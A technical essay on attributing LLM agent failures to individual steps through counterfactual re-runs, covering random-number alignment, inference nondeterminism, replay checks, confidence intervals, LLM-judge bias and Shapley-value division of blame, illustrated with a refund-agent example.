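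The first obstacle in an agent's run is that the original action and its replacement can differ in length. Suppose the original has 20 tokens and the replacement has 25. If both arms read their random numbers from one continuous sequence, every later token in the second arm gets a number five places further along than its counterpart in the first. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Same Luck, Different Choice* by labelling each number with its turn, its line within the turn and its position within the line, so the two arms are aligned again at the start of the next turn.

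They tested the labels on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. At each of 1,036 decisions, they estimated the true effect from 128 re-runs, then checked how often an estimate that used less compute got the direction of the effect wrong. They excluded decisions with a true effect below 0.05 from this check.

| Random numbers in the two arms | Correlation of outcomes | Wrong direction |
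|---|---|---|
| Labelled by turn, line and position | 0.57 | 6.9% |
| One seed for the whole run | 0.29 | 14.8% |
| Independent | 0.02 | 20.4% |

Labels cannot help much once the two arms see different things. If the replacement leads to a different search query, the model reads different documents, its token probabilities change, and the same random numbers select different words. Surio and colleagues prove that if the probabilities differ by at most ε (in total variation) at each of L tokens, the two texts are identical with probability at least

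((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᴸ

For ε = 0.001 and L = 1,000, this guarantees only 14%. In the experiment, the correlation was 0.72 for decisions that had almost no effect and 0.21 for decisions with effects above 0.4. Common random numbers are therefore most useful for confirming that an event was harmless, and help much less with events that determined the run's outcome.

Shah left common random numbers to future work because contexts diverge. Results from Surio and colleagues suggest that this was too pessimistic for short runs with repeatable tools. But their agents made at most eight search calls, whereas the back-office failures from *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps. Surio and colleagues' proof that shared draws introduce no bias also averages over the random draws of the original run. Failure attribution starts from runs selected because they failed, so the proof does not apply when the analyst reuses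 the draws from the failed run.

### Models that differ at temperature 0

So far we have assumed that the experimenter controls the model's randomness. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token, does not guarantee identical outputs. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

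Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. The output therefore depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote these operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 completions in its test were identical. In a separate speed test, a set of requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the rewritten code and 26 seconds with the standard software.

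In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0, the standard deviation across the combinations was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both figures fell to zero when the model calculated with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result. Its explanation seems better, because removing the effect of batch size was enough to make the completions identical.

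Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can therefore reproduce its output exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that results from Thinking Machines Lab's operations still depend on the type of GPU, and proposes a version whose results are identical across types.

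Customers of a hosted model cannot make these changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but the result agrees with the other evidence. Re-running an agent on a hosted model can usually answer only questions about the distribution of runs.

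### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that every attribution based on re-runs should come with a replay certificate, which reports how often restored runs match uninterrupted ones. For the refund case, we could restore the state before event A and have a fixed script look up the order, read the policy and issue a refund in a test system. We would compare every result with the same script's results in an uninterrupted run, repeat this for many states, and report how often they matched. The required rate has to be set in advance. The certificate should also include a test of the check itself, such as altering a field in the restored state to see whether the check detects the change. Their own check detected all 45 such alterations, but it missed the random stream because it could only examine fields in the snapshot.

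The evidence needed to show that a restore worked depends on the claim it will support. If the claim is about one particular run, the restored and uninterrupted continuations must match exactly when given the same random draws. For a claim about a distribution, the evidence must show that restored and uninterrupted runs differ by less than a stated margin on a named measure, such as the failure rate. If about half the runs fail, it takes about 770 continuations of each kind to narrow the 95% interval for the difference to ±5 percentage points.

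Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined methods including DoVer, REFLECT, Who&When Pro and Shah's software, and none of them reports a certificate of this kind. Shah proposes an action-match rate, which is how often the model repeats its recorded action on replay, but gives no figures for it. This rate would be hard to interpret for an agent that samples at random. Our support agent misreads the order 30% of the time, so even a perfect restoration would reproduce event A in only 30% of attempts. A script that always acts the same way avoids this problem.

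The finding covers a limited selection of papers, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied their full standard to an agent. Comparable checks exist elsewhere, for example in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), which studies trained agents in a fire simulator and saves the state of every random-number generator. Its replays reproduced the original fire updates exactly and matched the credits calculated during training to within nine billionths. This is much easier with a simulator that runs in a single program than with a language model on someone else's server.

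### Payments, e-mails and other lasting effects

Some tools change things that no snapshot can restore. If we re-ran the refund case 100 times against the real payment system, the customer might receive dozens of refunds. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses simulated ones. The experimenter can also record each tool's responses and play them back, as Li and colleagues do for tasks that contact outside websites. But a recording contains answers only to the requests the original agent made, and a replacement may well lead the agent to ask for something else. Li and colleagues exclude a task when a request has no match in the recording. In an attribution study, excluding such tasks would tend to remove the cases where the replacement changed the agent's behaviour most.

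Even with a safe copy of every tool, the analyst has to decide how much of the past to undo. Suppose we return to the point just after the wrong refund, change the misreading in the history to a correct reading, and let the agent continue. The ledger still contains the payment, so the run still fails unless the agent reverses it. This run measures a controlled direct effect, which is the influence of the misreading's text on later steps once the money has gone out. The same failure therefore doesn't show that the misreading had no effect, because the total effect includes the payment it led to. To measure the total effect, we have to restart from before the misreading or correct both the history and the ledger.

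Editing only the history also creates a contradiction, because the log shows the refund as rejected while the ledger still shows it as paid. As with an altered observation, the result may depend on how the agent handles that contradiction.

A large part of an error can remain in the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct version of the code each time, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the later failures to the inherited code. Correcting the agent's conversation while leaving that code in place would not have prevented those failures.

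## Measuring the effect of a single event

Once we can restore a state and have chosen a replacement event, we can estimate the original event's effect by running the agent from there many times and counting how often it still fails. Shah's Causal Agent Replay does this for every step of a failed run, puts a confidence interval around each result, and uses a rule to pick one step as the cause.

### Redrawing one step and running on

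For each step k, the procedure is:

1. Keep every action before step k as it was in the recorded run.
2. Have the same model choose its action at step k again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this K times and calculate p̂ₖ, the share of re-runs that fail.
5. Subtract p̂ₖ from the outcome of the recorded run, which counts as 1 because it failed.

The estimated effect of step k is therefore 1 − p̂ₖ. Shah gives no recommended value for K.

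The attribution relies on do_resample, the one of the software's five operations that makes the fresh draw in step 2. Shah calls it the null intervention because it redraws only the decision and leaves the policy unchanged.

### An early redraw changes every later event

In step 3 the agent makes all its later decisions again too, so the effect of step k includes whatever those new decisions change. In the refund case, where A is the misread order, B the skipped policy check and C the polite reply, the procedure gives these results with unlimited re-runs:

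| Restart at | Events drawn again | Probability of failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B and C | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| B | B and C | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| C | C | 1 | 0 |

A and B are equally responsible. The failure needed both errors, and the agent is equally likely to make either one. A gets the larger number only because it comes first, so restarting there gives the agent two chances to avoid the refund instead of one.

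Any event early in a run can also get a large effect this way, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose the agent had greeted the customer before looking up the order. Restarting at the greeting redraws A and B as well, so the greeting gets an effect of 0.91, the same as the misreading.

One of the failures that Canale and Soulis collected seems to show this happening. The agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, and the only fault the checking program found was a missing or incomplete e-mail to that customer. The agent had sent an e-mail at step 43. Canale and Soulis went back to step 42, a refund of 2.66 euros, and had the agent repeat exactly the same refund. Three of the five continuations succeeded, presumably because the agent then wrote a better e-mail. Compared with the recorded failure, the refund would have an effect of 0.6, although nothing about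 it had changed. (When they repeated the original action at step 34, none of the five continuations succeeded, so these small counts are noisy.)

### The point-of-commitment rule

Shah recognises this confound and concludes that the size of an effect cannot locate the cause. The point-of-commitment rule instead selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. This is the last step where redrawing can still rescue the run, so it is where the outcome became fixed. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process in which only the middle step matters, and it selected that step.

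In the refund case, the rule selects B, the skipped policy check, only because it came after the misreading. Both errors were necessary for the wrong refund. If the agent had skipped the policy check first and then misread the order, the refund would have been the same, but the rule would have selected the misreading. The policy check was still the agent's last chance to avoid the wrong refund, so a developer who wants to add a human approval could sensibly put it there.

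The rule can also miss the last error, because a redraw has no effect on a mistake that the agent makes every time. If our agent never checked the policy, redrawing B would not prevent the failure, and the rule would select A. If the agent also misread this order every time, the rule would select nothing.

### Re-running the recorded action

A more direct way to deal with the confound is to compare the redraw with Canale and Soulis's placebo, the re-run of the recorded action. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, also re-runs the recorded action. In terms of failures, the effect of step k is then

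(failure rate with the recorded action at k) − (failure rate with a new action at k)

Luck after step k now affects both sides of the comparison equally, so the greeting's effect falls from 0.91 to 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A's effect is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, B's is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and C's is 0.

An analyst who already restarts at every step needs no extra runs for this comparison. Keeping the recorded action at step k and redrawing everything after it is the same experiment as restarting at step k + 1, so the analyst only needs the difference between the failure rates for restarts at steps k and k + 1.

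A and B still get different numbers. When the agent redraws B, it usually checks the policy and stops the refund whether or not it misread the order, so a correct reading prevents fewer failures. If we instead keep B at its factual value, A's effect is 0.70. The control removes the false effect of the greeting, but it cannot divide responsibility between two errors that cause a failure only when they occur together.

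### An interval from ten re-runs

So far we have used exact probabilities, but an analyst has only a limited number of re-runs. Suppose that 3 of 10 re-runs from event B fail. The usual textbook interval for a proportion is

p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

which gives 0.02 to 0.58. This formula assumes that p̂ follows a normal distribution, an assumption that works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals often miss the true value in small evaluations of language models, and considers the Wilson interval as an alternative. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for results close to 0 or 1:

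[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of re-runs and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The term z²/2n and the denominator move the centre of the interval towards 0.5, and the term z²/4n² keeps its width above zero even when every re-run ends the same way.

For 3 failures in 10, z² = 3.84, so the centre is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.356. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)/1.384 = 0.248, so the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.60. If we take the recorded failure as certain, the effect of B is between 0.40 and 0.89.

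Redrawing C never prevents the refund, so all 10 re-runs fail. The interval for the failure rate then runs from 1/1.384 = 0.72 to 1, so the effect of C lies between 0 and 0.28. Ten failures out of ten therefore do not show that an event is harmless.

The formula also assumes that the re-runs are independent. Re-runs from one restored state, each with its own seed, meet this assumption for questions about that particular failure, but not for questions about an agent's failures in general, because re-runs of the same failure tend to end alike. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* had the same problem with repeated trials of a language model in the same game and situation. Its intervals for individual models became about four times as wide when it resampled whole groups of trials instead of treating each trial as independent.

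### Why the bootstrap can have no width

Shah uses the Wilson interval for the failure rate and a bootstrap interval for the effect. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes the simplest kind of bootstrap, the percentile bootstrap. The program draws a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the observed results and calculates the statistic. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the calculated values as the ends of the interval.

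If all ten re-runs failed, every bootstrap sample also consists of ten failures, so the failure rate is always 1 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had the same problem in their replay tests, where the final grade differed in 0 of 24 states and the bootstrap interval ran from 0 to 0. They note that an exact method for proportions would put the upper limit at 0.14, although their 24 states were not a random sample.

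The difference from the recorded run has the same problem. There is only one recorded run, and resampling a single value always returns that value, so the bootstrap treats the original failure as certain. For event C, the bootstrap interval for the effect therefore runs from 0 to 0, while the Wilson interval extends to 0.28. If redrawing an event would rescue 10% of runs, all ten re-runs would still fail with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and in that case the analyst would report an effect of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

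Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated pass-or-fail data and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true value. With 15 observations, the bootstrap interval contained it only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. With 100 observations, the figures were 91% and 95%.

For a difference between two sets of re-runs, an analyst can combine two Wilson intervals with a method published by Robert Newcombe in 1998. Let p₁ be the failure rate with the recorded action, with interval (l₁, u₁), and p₂ the rate with the redraw, with interval (l₂, u₂). The interval for the effect then runs from

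(p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) to (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

If the recorded policy decision at B leads to failure in 10 of 10 runs and the redraw leads to failure in 3 of 10, the estimate is 0.70 and the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.89. The lower limit is further from the estimate than before because this interval no longer assumes that the original failure was certain.

### How the rule depends on the number of re-runs

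The point-of-commitment rule depends only on whether an interval excludes zero, so its result can change with more re-runs. Suppose that in 5% of re-runs from C, the agent notices its mistake while rewriting the reply and reverses the refund, which gives C a real effect of 0.05. If all the other re-runs fail, a percentile bootstrap interval excludes zero once at least four re-runs have succeeded, for any K of 10 or more. The chance of this at C is about 0.1% for K = 10 and 74% for K = 100, so the rule almost always selects the skipped policy check with 10 re-runs and usually selects the polite reply with 100.

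A Wilson interval would make the rule even more sensitive. Its upper limit is below 1 once one re-run succeeds, so a single success would satisfy the rule at any K. The score that Bonagiri and colleagues use has a similar problem, since one success in K attempts marks a step as responsible.

Neither answer involves a statistical error, since the reply has a real effect. But almost any late event will have some small effect, and with enough re-runs the rule will select that event. Setting a minimum effect in advance would help. For example, the analyst could name the latest event whose interval lies entirely above 0.2. More re-runs would then make the answer more stable.

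The rule also tests many events at once. When both sides of the comparison are random, a 95% interval for an event with no effect has about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero. Suppose 20 such events follow the last event that had an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above zero would be 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%. Because the rule picks the latest event whose interval is above zero, any of these false positives would replace the correct answer. Comparing each redraw with the recorded run would be worse, because every chance recovery would then count as an effect.

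The standard remedy for false positives across many tests is a stricter threshold. Canale and Soulis apply the Holm correction to 78 pairwise comparisons of 13 diagnosing models. It checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/78, the next against 0.05/77, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. None of the 78 differences is significant after the correction. Testing each of 20 events at 0.05/20 would keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, but the analyst would need about 1.9 times as many re-runs to detect the same effect.

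### How many re-runs an effect needs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a formula for planning such experiments. If both sides have n re-runs and a failure rate near p, the standard error of the difference is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). The smallest effect that the experiment will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is (1.96 + 0.84) times this standard error. Solving for n gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/effect)²

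The number is largest at p = 0.5. The last column of the table is for an analyst who tests every event in a 66-step run, the average length of the failed runs in Canale and Soulis, and uses each set of re-runs for two neighbouring comparisons.

| Effect to detect | Re-runs on each side | Re-runs for 66 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | about 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 392 | about 26,000 |

Detecting an effect one third as large takes nine times as many re-runs. To detect A's effect of 0.21 in the refund case, where the failure rates are 0.3 and 0.09, we need about 52 re-runs on each side, or about 30 with common random numbers. With 10 re-runs on each side and p = 0.5, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.63.

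It is easy to overestimate an experiment's ability to detect small effects. In an earlier draft of their plan for a large experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote that it could detect differences of 4 to 5 percentage points, but they later corrected this to 8 to 10.

Canale and Soulis used only five re-runs on each side. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they average over 62 failures to score a diagnosing model, and even these averages have intervals of about ±10 points. Five re-runs give little information about a single event. At step 42 in the example above, one model proposed a different refund amount, and none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the original refund. Even for this 60-point difference, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.17.

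Zhang's experiment gives an idea of what more re-runs can achieve. A 7-billion-parameter model carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Zhang chose 172 steps, four from each of 43 runs, and compared the recorded action at each step with the average of four alternatives. Zhang did 16 re-runs for each of the five actions, then repeated the whole experiment with new seeds, for a total of 27,520 re-runs. This took 28 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

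In the second set of re-runs, the interval excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 steps. The median interval width was 0.589, on a scale where effects range from −1 to 1. Zhang's intervals are conservative because they combine the worst cases of five separate 99% intervals, so a less strict method would probably have detected more effects. However, they correct only for errors among the five actions at one step, not for testing 172 steps.

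The two sets agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.33. A few large effects probably account for most of the agreement, while many of the others were too close to zero to rank. Attribution mainly depends on the ranking of steps within a run, which was more reliable. The median correlation between the within-run rankings was 0.60, although Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs. The two sets agreed on which step had the higher value in 103 of the 150 pairs of steps that came from the same run and differed in both sets.

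### When a language model judges the outcome

All of these calculations assume that we know which re-runs failed. When a second language model judges the re-runs, U is the judge's score and v is the probability that the judge reports a failure. More re-runs reduce the effect of the judge's random errors, but they don't remove any bias in its scores.

Let a be the probability that the judge fails a good run, and b the probability that it passes a bad one. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is on average

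a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same on both sides of a comparison, the first a cancels in the difference, and the measured effect is the true effect times (1 − a − b). With a = b = 0.1, B's measured effect is 0.56 instead of 0.70, and A's is 0.17 instead of 0.21. The measured effect of a harmless event is still zero on average.

Comparing with the recorded run is riskier because that run counts as a certain failure, while the judge passes some of the re-runs by mistake. Redrawing C never prevents the wrong refund, but the judge passes 10% of these re-runs, so C appears to have an effect of 0.1. With K = 100, there is a 99% chance that at least four re-runs pass by mistake, which is enough for the bootstrap interval to exclude zero. The point-of-commitment rule then wrongly selects the polite reply, and a larger K makes this error almost certain.

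The judge's error rates can also depend on the event under test. Suppose every run issues a wrong refund, and the judge overlooks it in 10% of runs that end with a polite reply but in only 2% of runs that end with a curt one. Replacing the polite reply with a curt one then raises the measured failure rate from 0.90 to 0.98, so the polite reply seems to have prevented some failures although it had no effect on the refund. This biases even a comparison with the re-run original.

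Another problem is that a judge used to select failures can select mostly successful runs. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of its runs, and the judge mislabels 10% of the failures and 10% of the successes. The judge correctly reports 4.5% of all runs as failures, but wrongly reports another 9.5%. About two thirds of the reported failures are therefore successful runs, which contain no step that caused a failure.

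If people check a sample of the re-runs by hand, the analyst can estimate a and b and correct the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − a)/(1 − a − b)

With a = b = 0.1, this also makes the interval 1.25 times as wide, so the same precision requires about 1.6 times as many re-runs. Uncertainty in a and b widens the interval further. The hand-checked sample also has to include re-runs from both sides of the comparison, in case the judge's error rates differ between them.

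Scoring is simpler without the judge wherever a program can check the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed experiment uses a language model to prepare and verify the altered histories, but not to score outcomes.

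## Why the effects of interacting events do not add up, and how the Shapley value divides them

The probability of a wrong refund falls by 0.70 if the agent redoes only its misreading of the order (event A) or only its decision to skip the policy check (event B), and by 0.91 if it redoes both. The two separate effects add up to 1.40, which is more than 0.91 because the sum counts twice the cases in which either change alone would prevent the refund.

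Game theorists call the events players, and the set S of events that we keep a coalition. Leaving out the polite reply (event C), the failure probabilities v(S) are

v(∅) = 0.09, v(A) = v(B) = 0.3, v(AB) = 1

The effect of A with B kept is v(AB) − v(B) = 0.70. With B redrawn, it is v(A) − v(∅) = 0.21, and the effects of the two events then add up to only 0.42. Shah describes the extreme case, in which the agent almost never repeats an error. The true total is then close to 1, but the separate effects add up to about 2 if we keep the other error and about 0 if the agent redraws it.

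### When either error is enough

Now suppose another customer is entitled to a refund, but the agent enters the wrong amount (event D) and the wrong bank account (event E). Either error alone makes the run fail. The agent makes each error independently with probability 0.3, so if it redoes both steps, it gets both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Therefore v(∅) is 0.51, and v(D), v(E) and v(DE) are all 1.

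| | Wrong refund (A and B) | Faulty payment (D and E) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each event, other event kept | 0.70 | 0 |
| Sum of these effects | 1.40 | 0 |
| Effect of each event, other event redrawn | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Sum of these effects | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Effect of redrawing both events | 0.91 | 0.49 |

An analyst who redraws one event at a time while keeping the other would find that neither D nor E affected the faulty payment. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) give the example of rain falling while a sprinkler is running. Both are causes of the wet grass, but changing only one of them leaves the grass wet. They conclude that an explanation has to consider changes to several variables at once.

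Testing each event with the other redrawn would reveal the effects of D and E but count them twice, and it would understate the effects of A and B. No single way of treating the other event works for both failures.

### Averaging over orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for games in which players earn money together and have to divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) explains it by imagining that the players join one at a time, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the average amount by which the group's total earnings rise when that player joins.

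For a failed run, we start with every event redrawn and restore the events to their factual values one at a time. If we restore A first, the probability of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3, so A adds 0.21, and restoring B then adds 0.70. If we restore B first, B adds 0.21 and A adds 0.70. Averaged over the two orders, each event contributes (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455, and the two contributions add up to 0.91. For the faulty payment, the event we restore first adds 0.49 and the other adds nothing, so D and E get 0.245 each.

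The sequence in which we restore events does not depend on their sequence in the run. If we restore B before A, we keep the agent's decision to skip the policy check while it reads the order again, even though the reading came earlier.

With n events, the Shapley contribution of event i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of events that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of events in S. There are n! possible orders. The events in S can come before i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining events can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the fraction is the probability that exactly the events in S come before i.

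If we include the polite reply, n = 3 and the formula for A has four terms. The set S is empty with probability 1/3, contains only B or only C with probability 1/6 each, and contains both with probability 1/3. This gives

φ_A = ⅓ × 0.21 + ⅙ × 0.70 + ⅙ × 0.21 + ⅓ × 0.70 = 0.455

so including C leaves A's contribution unchanged. Shah ran the calculation on an artificial process with the same structure, in which a run fails only if two of its three steps go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. Shah does not give the probability of repeating an error, but the exact total of 0.91 implies that it is 0.3, as in the refund case, so the exact contributions are also 0.455.

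Textbooks usually assume v(∅) = 0. In a failed run, v(∅) is the probability that the agent would fail again if it redid every event. The Shapley contributions exclude this probability, so they add up to v(all events) − v(∅), not to 1. When an agent often fails at a task, there is less to divide among the events of any one failure, which is part of the reason D and E get smaller numbers than A and B.

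### The four axioms

The average over orders is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Most of the literature states additivity in the slightly stronger form of linearity.

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the total effect, which is 0.91 for the wrong refund.
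- **Symmetry:** two events get equal contributions if they make the same difference whichever other events we keep.
- **Null player:** an event that never makes a difference gets 0, as the polite reply does.
- **Linearity:** if we average two measures of failure, such as wrong payments and missing e-mails, the contributions are the averages of those for each measure.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives only three axioms. Its efficiency axiom applies to any group that contains all the players who make a difference, which already implies that the other players get nothing.

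To see why these conditions allow only one answer, we can write the wrong refund as a sum of separate pieces:

v(S) = 0.09 + 0.21 (if S contains A) + 0.21 (if S contains B) + 0.49 (if S contains both)

B is a null player in the piece that depends only on A, so A gets all 0.21 of it. Likewise, B gets all of the piece that depends only on B. The last piece treats A and B alike, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 0.245 each. By linearity, we can add these shares, so each event gets 0.21 + 0.245 = 0.455. For the faulty payment, the pieces are a constant 0.51, 0.49 for D, 0.49 for E, and −0.49 for both, so each event gets 0.49 − 0.245 = 0.245. We can split any v this way, with one piece for each group of events, so the same argument works for runs of any length.

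An analyst with only one failed run can still use the axioms to justify the Shapley value, although they describe how a rule should treat many different games. Neyman showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms even when they are applied only to games made by adding and subtracting the subgames of a single game. A subgame is the same game with some of its players left out.

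### The interaction behind the contributions

A developer who knows only that A and B contributed 0.455 each cannot tell whether it would have been enough to fix one of them. For that, we need their interaction:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.09 = +0.49

For the faulty payment, the same calculation gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.51 = −0.49. The interaction is the change in one event's effect when we keep the other event instead of having the agent redraw it. Keeping B raises A's effect from 0.21 to 0.70, and keeping E lowers D's effect from 0.49 to 0.

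*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) compares a positive interaction between decision criteria to a logical "and", and a negative one to an "or". *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) suggests that the interaction can be expected to be close to the group's own Shapley value when players succeed only together, and close to minus that value when each can succeed alone. This holds exactly for the faulty payment. For the wrong refund, the interaction is only about half of the total of 0.91, because the agent sometimes repeats the redrawn error, so each event has some effect even without the other.

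Two events can interact without one influencing the other. Here the agent makes errors A and B independently, and they interact only in their effect on the outcome. The size of the interaction depends on the scale. It is 0.49 when we measure effects as differences in probability, which is the scale on which the contributions add up. If we measured effects as ratios, there would be no interaction, because keeping A multiplies the probability of failure by 3⅓ whether or not we keep B.

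### More than two events

With more events, the interaction between i and j can depend on which of the others we keep. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, average over these possibilities. For a pair of events, their Shapley interaction index is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

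where S runs over every set that contains neither i nor j. They derive the weights from a simple requirement. Suppose we treat i and j as a single event and calculate its Shapley contribution. We then subtract the contribution of i in a game without j, and that of j in a game without i. What remains is the interaction. For the wrong refund this gives 0.91 − 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.49, as before. They also extend the index to groups of three or more.

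*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (Sharma, Li and Jiao, 2022) describes a computer system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs switch on, adding 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The largest can crash the system alone, while the other two can do so only together. In an example from Shapley, one person has a right-hand glove and two others each have a left-hand glove. A pair sells for one dollar and a single glove is worthless, so the owner of the right-hand glove is indispensable but needs one of the others.

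| | Crash | Gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the largest input, or of the right-hand glove | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Contribution of each of the others | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Interaction of the first with each of the others | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Interaction between the other two | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The two situations have identical contributions but need different repairs. Removing the right-hand glove would have prevented the sale, but removing the largest input would not have prevented the crash, because the other two were also on. Only the interactions distinguish the two cases. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes this limitation of the Shapley value explicit by describing a value of this kind as an interaction index that is zero for every group of more than one player.

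Interactions are most useful when the developer has to choose what to fix. If two events with large contributions have a strongly positive interaction, correcting either may be enough to prevent this failure, while a strongly negative interaction means that both probably need correcting. Interactions are also worth calculating when no single event has an effect but redrawing all of them does. A run of 66 events has 2,145 pairs, so reporting every pair is rarely sensible. Interactions are also noisier than contributions. With two events, A's contribution is half of v(AB) − v(B) + v(A) − v(∅), and the interaction combines the same four probabilities without halving, so its standard error is twice as large if we estimate each probability from separate re-runs.

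### Is the equal division a fact about the run?

The main objection to Shapley contributions concerns how they divide the piece of 0.49 that appears only when we keep both A and B. Experiments can establish that this piece exists, but no re-run could show that half of it belongs to the misreading and half to the skipped check. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, which makes sense for players with equal claims to a sum of money. Events have no such claims, and we don't have to divide the whole effect among single events.

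We could instead restore the events only in the order in which they happened. This gives A 0.21 and B 0.70, the same numbers we got by comparing each redraw with a re-run of the recorded action. These contributions add up to 0.91, and the polite reply's contribution is zero. They also satisfy linearity and violate only symmetry. Someone who holds the agent more responsible for its last chance to avoid the refund could reasonably prefer them.

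A defender of the Shapley value can reply that every order divides the total correctly, so we need a good reason to choose one of them. Lee and colleagues average over all orders for roughly this reason, since a variable's apparent contribution depends on its place in the order. This is a good argument for using 0.455 to summarize A's effects in different circumstances, but 0.455 is still not a measured share of the causation. Readers are less likely to mistake it for one if the report also gives the 0.21, the 0.70 and the interaction.

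### A contribution is not the gain from a repair

An event's contribution averages over situations in which the other events have also changed, while a repair usually changes one event and leaves the others alone. The event with the largest contribution may therefore not be the best one to fix first. The next table compares the contributions with what a repair would achieve, both in the recorded run and in new runs of the same request.

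| | Misreading (A) | Wrong amount (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley contribution | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Drop in failure probability if the agent redoes only this event | 0.70 | 0 |
| Drop if we correct only this event | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in the failure rate of new runs if the agent never makes this error | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Error A contributes more than error D, and correcting it would have prevented the failure in the recorded run. But in new runs, preventing error D would avoid more than twice as many failures as preventing error A. The agent rarely makes errors A and B together, so the wrong refund is uncommon.

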